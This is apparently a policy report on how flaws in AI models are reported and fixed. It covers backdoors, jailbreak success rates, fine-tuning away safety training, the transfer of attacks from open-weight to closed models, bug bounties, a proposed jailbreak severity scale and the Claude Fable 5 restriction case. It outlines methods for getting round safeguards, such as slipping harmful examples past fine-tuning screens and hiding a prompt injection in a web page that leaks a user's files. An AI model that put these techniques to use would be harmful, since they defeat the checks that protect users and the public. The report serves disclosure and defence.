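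Anyone can inspect open weights, but this helps less than being able to inspect open code. Zingg and colleagues explain that a reader can follow what a line of code does but cannot read a model's behaviour off its weights. Researchers have built detectors that work on many backdoored models, but these often miss poisoning that has no trigger, and theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to somebody with full access to the weights. Repair is also unreliable. Further training can teach the model to hide the behaviour better, and only retraining from scratch is sure to remove it, which is too expensive to do for every discovery.

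Users want to be rid of a backdoor, and unlike the victims of a jailbreak, they can protect themselves by switching to another model. If the backdoor is only in a copy that someone altered and uploaded under the original name, the original weights need no repair. Users can detect the altered copy by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. But if the backdoor is in the original, the developer may have put it there, and a private report to the developer, the normal first step in coordinated disclosure, could warn the culprit. The finder may be unable to tell whether the developer is responsible, because a third party could have poisoned the training data before the developer collected it.

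### Jailbreaks and the limits of patching

A programmer who fixes a buffer overrun can often show that the same input no longer does harm. A model produces new text for every request, and Zingg and colleagues doubt that any patch could limit it to safe answers. Developers can still make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, though testing shows that they differ greatly in how far they have done so.

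FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the safeguards of leading models, found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). An earlier test suggests that some developers do not fix even public jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused all the researchers' direct requests for help with chemical, biological and other attacks. However, a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on V4-Pro every time without changes.

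FAR.AI presents this as an example of the danger of open weights, and it is true that nobody can patch the copies people have downloaded. But the researchers ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have blocked the known prompt for everyone, as a closed developer would. It could also have trained V4-Pro to resist the prompt before releasing the weights. It apparently did neither, or tried without success. An outsider who had reported the jailbreak privately would have been waiting for a fix that DeepSeek was able to attempt but did not deliver.

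Closed-weight models vary widely too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading closed models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but they jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A well-funded attacker may still be able to jailbreak the more expensive models, and the developer of a closed model may not fix a flaw well even though it can fix it. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that OpenAI and Google both made fixes after it shared its findings, but that many of the problems it finds have no technical solution yet.

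Many people use open-weight models through an online service, which its operator can patch. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on two services. Moonshot's own service had a filter in front of the model, while another company served the official weights without one. The same weights can therefore be better protected on one host than on another. A host's filter also stops fewer people than a closed developer's, because blocked users can switch to a more permissive host or download the weights. The filter would still slow down people who lack the skill or hardware to run the weights themselves, and it would protect a deployer whose customers are trying to misuse its product.

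### Unexpected dangerous capabilities

Sometimes testers discover that a model has a dangerous capability nobody knew about, and there may be no specific prompt to block. American and British government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, where taking full control required 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack at least once, though the simulated network had no defenders who might have noticed and stopped it. TechInformed reports that the agencies judged it capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from helping to develop exploits.

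The developer of a closed-weight model that received such a result after release could limit the capability to vetted customers or withdraw the model. Moonshot could do neither with the weights it had already published, but it could change its next model. It said that it had removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and exercises while keeping the model's general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would be better at hacking than any existing model.

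K3.1 Pro was still a strong attacker despite the filtering. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a closed-weight model that Anthropic had released in June. The test didn't include an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, so the filtering may still have had some effect. Moonshot may even have met its stated aim, since Mythos 5 was no longer the most capable closed model. But the result fits an earlier worry of Casper and colleagues, who thought it an open question whether filtering could remove an ability closely tied to useful ones, and gave offensive and defensive hacking as an example.

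Withdrawing a capability from a closed model also helps only for a limited time. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on offensive cyber tasks, and its latest results suggest that the gap has broadly held. If Anthropic or OpenAI restricts a dangerous skill it finds in its model, someone may release an open-weight model with the same skill later that year.

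### How long do safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Developers usually make a model refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals after it has learned most of what it knows. This training doesn't remove the knowledge, and someone who has the weights can train the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

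In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models withstand tampering. They tried nine kinds of attack on each model, mostly fine-tuning, with 40 settings for each attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but has become incompetent is less dangerous. With the best attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five that other researchers had specially trained to resist tampering.

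Methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge have done little better. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. Hossain and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without realising. Unlike someone misusing the model, that company probably wants a fix, and it could add a filter or repeat the safety training.

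O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried instead to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. In the strictest version, they removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, for the last stage of training, they ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept the ones it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

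The researchers tested the models on weapons-related biology that is not dangerous in itself. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one on this biology and about as well on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, over ten times better than safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

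The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody gave it to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such topics prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the papers. This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web, though someone who can find the right paper with a search engine gains less from the model.

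The attack is also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks in about 17 hours on two processors, or 8.5 processor-hours each. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) rounds this up to ten, which would cost $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, and some people lack one or both.

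Maiwald and colleagues then tested filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins, which developers usually release with open weights. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of some models' training data. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viruses but about as well on others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. This took more computing for larger models, but cost at most about $80 even for the largest.

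Later work has made unwanted knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the training data and also interrupted training at intervals to push the model away from that knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. In a model with a billion weights, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, an attack would cost about $1,000, which might put off a curious individual but not an organised group.

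Developers have to apply all these methods before release. The methods can reduce the number of dangerous flaws in the next open-weight model, but they don't help someone who has found a flaw in the current one. Casper and colleagues also expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removing them laborious.

Closed-weight models share part of this weakness, because some developers let customers fine-tune them through a service. The developer screens the customer's data, but Hossain and colleagues describe ways of getting past the screening, such as mixing a small proportion of harmful examples into harmless ones. The resulting model has weaker safeguards, but it stays on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore still fix the flaw by deleting the model, banning the customer and improving the screening. Disclosure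 rules should treat a report about a fine-tuning service like other reports about closed models, even if the researcher developed the attack on an open-weight one.

### Do attacks on open models work on closed ones?

Open weights let an attacker calculate how a small change to a prompt affects the model's answer, and then refine the prompt thousands of times without a provider watching. If the finished prompt also works on a closed model, publishing it as a flaw in the open model exposes both. Bengio and colleagues list this transfer of attacks among the risks of open weights. Recent measurements confirm that attacks transfer, but much more between some models than others.

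*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models from three families. The more similarly two models represented text internally, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer. This suggests that a jailbreak for an open-weight model will probably also work on its lightly altered derivatives, which would also explain why the old DeepSeek jailbreak worked on the new version.

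A model's size also affects how well attacks transfer. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed successful attacks among several open-weight models and found that they often transferred in only one direction. Attacks developed on other models were much less successful against the largest one. The paper therefore recommends using large open-weight models to develop attacks that transfer widely. As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, they may become better test beds for attacks on closed models.

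*JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on other models. Averaged over two ways of choosing the prompts, the attacks succeeded 56.5% of the time on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, but only 24.0% on Meta's Llama-3.2-11B. They did not always work better within the Qwen family, since they succeeded more often on the smallest Llama model (50.2%) than on the smallest Qwen model (35.5%). Success rates were lowest on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's Gemini models were in between.

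These results suggest that a jailbreak for a small or old open-weight model poses little threat to the best-protected closed models. The threat could be greater if the attack was designed to transfer or the closed model has weaker safeguards. Before publishing, a finder can test the prompt on the main closed services, although this may break their terms of use. If it works there, the finder has a good reason to tell those developers first, because they can fix the flaw in their own models even though the open-weight model will stay as it is.

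The risk of publishing an attack also depends on its type. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a model's input, such as the text of a prompt, can transfer to other models, while attacks on the numbers it computes internally generally don't. An outsider couldn't use such an internal attack on a closed model anyway, because it requires access to the model's workings. Publishing an internal attack therefore poses little direct risk to closed services, whereas anyone can copy and paste a working prompt.

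### Can weights have a CVE identifier?

Software around models already receives CVE identifiers, such as CVE-2025-32434 for the PyTorch flaw. A prompt injection can get one too. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a stranger's email extract confidential data. That entry is for Copilot, which Microsoft could repair on its own servers, and not for the language model inside it.

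An identifier for the weights themselves would make sense for some flaws. A backdoor that makes a downloaded model leak its user's files damages confidentiality in the way the CVE definition requires. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 does not, and neither does an unexpected ability to hack. The catalogue would thus mostly cover flaws that the people running the model want to fix, which is reasonable because they are the ones who look up identifiers and act on them.

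A vulnerability entry could easily name the original model affected, because a published file of weights never changes and its hash identifies it exactly. Derivative models are harder to identify, because fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, and the person who did it may not have recorded where the weights came from. A useful entry would have to name the original, warn that derivatives probably have the same flaw, and give users a way to test their own copy. It might also have to leave the fixed version blank. CERT/CC already publishes flaws that have no patch, so this need not prevent an entry, but a company using the affected model would have to switch to another or restrict what the model can do instead of installing an update.

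## How are flaws in closed-weight models reported and handled today?

Someone who finds a flaw in a closed-weight model knows which company can fix it, but that company may have no way to receive the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, at 36% of the companies. Only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

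The researchers chose the companies from the research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product, from general models to data-science platforms. They looked for each company's policy on the main bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites publish security contacts, and through web searches. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI. They sorted the statements about AI by topic and compared them with archived versions to track changes up to August 2025.

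Companies that develop their own models did better than the rest. Only 8% of them had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and about half mentioned AI in their policies. Policies that mentioned AI were more likely than others to include a safe harbour (67% versus 18%). A company may act on a report about AI even if its policy doesn't mention AI. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through the tool's agent.

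Many AI products run on another company's model, so someone who finds a flaw in the model may report it to a company that cannot retrain it. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward these reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use and where to report its flaws.

### Which flaws developers accept

The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of AI flaw, as Piao and colleagues counted them.

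| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting reports | Policies excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model or its secrets (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

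The numbers are small, but companies clearly prefer reports about flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. Most companies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. So third-party attack flaws are usually in scope, while misuse flaws usually are not. Prompt injection falls in between because it can be either.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Seven regarded the behaviour as normal for the model, eight wanted evidence of a real effect, and five objected that finders could not reproduce such problems reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour were not separate vulnerabilities that it could fix directly.

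Google's first argument makes sense for an ordinary website, where people who attack only their own account harm nobody else. It fails for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, because the weapon's victims would be other people. The second argument is stronger. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But a developer can block a particular jailbreak, just as software companies fix individual bugs even though they don't expect to find them all.

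People often argue that open-weight models should be treated differently because their flaws are hard to fix, but companies were already using the same reason to exclude jailbreaks of models on their own servers.

When Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products, it continued to exclude jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report them, but prefers that they use the feedback tools inside its products because it thinks that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

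Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave them no receipt and no way to track their report. The other was a form for explaining why an answer was illegal in the user's country. Both are for complaints about a single answer, so a finder has nowhere to describe a method that works on many requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

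### Bounties and other channels

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most specific arrangements for jailbreaks. The table compares their channels with Google's bounty.

| Channel | What it covers | Who can report | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement; up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Anyone | No reward advertised |
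| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Anyone | No payment or non-disclosure agreement; finders agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement; $50,000 |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Prompt injection against agents and some other abuse, but not jailbreaks | Researchers who apply through the public programme | Rewards for valid reports |
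| Google's AI bounty | Security and abuse flaws in AI products, but not jailbreaks | Outside researchers | Up to $20,000 |

Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks in 2024 with a limited group of invited researchers, and now takes applications all year. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted researchers get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to Anthropic's latest model with the safety classifiers running. They try to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the set, and Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. The fixed questions make it easier to decide whether a jailbreak is universal, but Anthropic keeps its grading guide private and makes the final decision.

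OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. This programme, too, sets a fixed biological challenge, and it may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

Prompt injection can be reported through a more public route. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched its safety bounty for attacks in which an attacker's text takes over someone else's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. This threshold is a sensible replacement for the Linux kernel developers' all-or-nothing test. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if it can take specific steps to fix them.

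People who find a jailbreak but are not in a bounty programme have worse options. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats, but Anthropic does not promise there to reply or to give legal protection for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people outside bounty programmes have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that helps with chemical or biological weapons, which is too strong in Anthropic's case because of this form.

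Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email, although its security bounty excludes them. Its bounty rules of May 2026 give one address, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives another. In the older policy, Anthropic asks people who find flaws that affect several companies' services to report them to each company separately, and promises never to restrict such reports.

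A company may not act on a flaw reported by email. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model behaviour from its bug bounty and directs those reports to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may be one reason for such silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue the developer. They have no direct evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason, and having too few people to answer reports would explain the silence equally well.

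### The dispute over confidentiality

The bounties' secrecy rules go well beyond a normal embargo. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers participants' prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

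There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A jailbreak is often text that anyone can copy, so publishing one before the developer has a fix could let people who couldn't have found it themselves misuse the model. The questions and the details of the classifiers could help an attacker prepare. Even after a fix, a small variation of the jailbreak could get past the new classifier, or the original could work on another company's model.

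Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full details should stay secret until there is a fix, but they object to secrecy with no end date. They also say the agreements don't clearly allow a finder to tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. This undermines part of the case for secrecy. If a jailbreak is dangerous because it works on several models, the other developers need to hear about it, and an agreement with the first developer may prevent the finder from telling them.

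Strict terms can also drive finders away. Some jailbreakers publish their findings on X instead of signing an agreement. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed the report on Fable 5, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic has argued that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

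Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would protect most of what a developer has good reason to hide, though even a general description might help a skilled attacker if the fix is weak.

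Anthropic already has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it treats biology differently because it came under much more outside pressure over cybersecurity, rather than because the risks differ. The timing supports their explanation, since Anthropic created the cyber programme just after the government restricted Fable 5. But biology may also warrant more caution, because a software maker can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, whereas there may be no comparable defence against instructions for making a pathogen.

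### The Claude Fable 5 case

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

In the test that led to the restrictions, Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. According to an article by Moussouris that Willison quotes, after the model agreed to fix the code, the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic describes one result as a demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. The two descriptions can both be true, because a script may test a patch by attempting the attack.

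On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, wherever they lived. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. In a statement that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no detailed explanation of the government's concern. It then suspended both models for everyone. Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

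Anthropic then worked with Amazon and the government to review the evidence. It found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, as could less capable closed models such as its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to Amazon's technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

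The fix made the model less useful because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Resilient Cyber describes running into Fable 5's classifiers while using the model to search for jailbreak research.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

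Sources disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this. Anthropic considered the finding a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Moussouris went further, arguing that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing code. By contrast, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that somebody had bypassed the restriction meant to stop the model from creating cyberattacks. According to Resilient Cyber, the government was concerned that a jailbreak could give a leading model's offensive abilities to people who would misuse them.

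A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, using methods that included look-alike text characters and fictional stories. Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its comparison with other models is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have achieved, because on harder code Fable 5 might have found vulnerabilities that Kimi K2.7 could not. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but it did not publish the tests behind that statement.

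The comparison also suggests that the order was an ineffective response to the specific finding. Anthropic could cut off every user's access to Fable 5 within hours, but people who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could keep using it to find the same vulnerabilities. The order would have protected people only if Fable 5 could do something more dangerous that other models couldn't.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

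Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. It began work on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in early July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

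A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level results, or a large speed-up for people who are already experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
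- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill somebody who knows the jailbreak needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept secret, gets zero.

The sum of the scores determines the initial level, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, even if it is broad, easy and public. Anthropic's examples range from a simple database attack found in common tutorials (CJS-0) to a public prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack (CJS-4), according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

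Assessors can raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak can't be mitigated soon because it exploits a basic ability of the model, if it combines dangerously with another known flaw, or if a single output is severe enough to need an urgent response.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging component. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and uses it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knows about it. The capability gain is large because no existing tool could find the flaw. If the technique found nothing else and its finder kept it secret, it would score zero for both breadth and discoverability, and the total might look modest. But assessors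 could raise the level because the model had found a critical new vulnerability in widely used software.

Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and it finds Log4Shell in the same way. Every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw, so the model gives attackers no new capability and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0, given what Anthropic found when it tested other models. A jailbreak that gets a closed model to do a task therefore adds little once an open-weight model can do the same task with its safeguards removed. This may already have made some Fable 5 jailbreaks less severe, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro later roughly matched Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests.

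If people used the scale for open-weight models, assessors could use its provision for jailbreaks without a near-term mitigation to raise the level of almost any jailbreak that gives attackers something new. A high rating would indicate danger without implying that the developer could remove it quickly.

The floor limits how far a developer can play down a finding, but the developer may still choose the four scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate their severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new scale but want developers to publish detailed grading criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert.

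Resilient Cyber similarly objects to letting the companies own the scale, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The author has a stake in this recommendation, having helped to found OWASP's own scoring project for AI. Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had the same problem with CVSS scores, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer uses them to set federal agencies' deadlines for installing patches.

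### Sharing reports between developers

Governments and industry have started to build parts of a common system. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute published principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards. They advised developers to address known weaknesses before launching a programme, define its scope clearly, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that a programme doesn't make a model safe by itself and that sorting the reports can take a lot of work. The biological bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic fit the advice about scope well because each has a predefined challenge, but a feedback button that gives the user no receipt falls short of the advice about tracking.

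The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that allows its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to exchange information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and publish how often they do. Currently, someone outside these companies who finds a flaw cannot know whether a report to one member will reach the others, and a developer outside the Forum may hear nothing.

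Besides notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to give it new safeguards to test and to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under a June 2026 executive order. It plans to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

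Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. A finder would submit a report once, at any time of year, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak against a standard that all the leading developers helped write, and ask outside specialists to check whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers contributed to, and release figures on how long each developer took to fix its models. FLARE-AI, the common reporting form, is an early step towards this because it can send reports to CERT/CC.

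The proposal would solve several problems with the current bounties. One developer could no longer keep a finding secret forever, and the finder wouldn't have to work out which other companies to tell. The authors would benefit from it, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Collecting the most dangerous jailbreaks in one place also creates a risk that a thief could get all of them at once, so the clearinghouse would need better security than an ordinary reporting inbox.

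The embargo is meant to give developers a reasonable time to fix their models, which suits closed-weight services. Disclosure is harder to schedule for a jailbreak that also works on an open-weight model, because copies already downloaded will be no safer when the embargo ends.

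## Who can act on a report about an open-weight model?

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden sentence on a web page can make an agent running on GLM-5.3 send its user's files to a stranger. Z.AI has published the model's weights, so the report matters to six kinds of recipient: Z.AI, the platform that distributes the weights, companies that run the model as a paid service, people who have published altered versions, organisations that have built it into their products, and private users. Because this is a third-party attack flaw, nearly all of them would want to know, but the researcher could easily contact only a few.

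Tse and colleagues divide responsibility along similar lines in the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. They argue that companies that adapt, host or deploy a model each need their own risk management procedures, because the developer's internal controls don't extend to them. This description of the problem is accurate, although Z.AI has an interest in sharing the burden with others. The framework has much less on how a report would get from one party to the next. For the lowest-risk releases it mentions only "available feedback channels", and it leaves open who is accountable when someone modifies a model to do harm.

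### From the developer to the private user

Z.AI can do the most about the flaw, because it can retrain the model, publish new weights and protect its own service in the meantime. The company is easy to identify but harder to contact privately. In early September 2026, the model card for *GLM-5.3* had benchmark scores, instructions for running the model and a citation, but no section on reporting flaws. The model's Hugging Face page has a discussion tab, where threads called "Security issue: ZCode" and "Behavioral problems" appear among questions about prices and offers of new benchmark results. Anyone can read these threads, so describing a working attack there amounts to full disclosure, even if the finder perhaps didn't intend it.

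Meta's 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 listed separate contacts for problems with the model, risky output, security bugs and breaches of the policy. In its model card for R1, from the same year, DeepSeek gave a general service address and invited people to raise issues publicly. A finder who uses a general address can at least send a report, but doesn't know who will read it or when publishing it will be safe.

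Hugging Face could put a warning on the model's page or remove the model, which would help people who haven't downloaded it yet. Tse and colleagues say such platforms are "where oversight actually happens", but they also cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative. A security warning could easily disappear in the same way, unless the platform copied it to every derivative it knew about.

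Companies that host GLM-5.3 as a service are particularly useful recipients of a report. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running the model and calls the hardware hurdle brutal, so many people will have to pay a host to use it. A host can filter requests, restrict the tools an agent may use and replace the weights for all its customers at once. It also has their contact details. A host can do almost everything for its customers that the developer of a closed model could, but it may lack the skills or money to retrain the model.

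Z.AI's licence might help it find the biggest hosts. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to outsiders as a service. Z.AI could ask for a security contact during that review. Smaller hosts don't need a review, although they may be less well protected.

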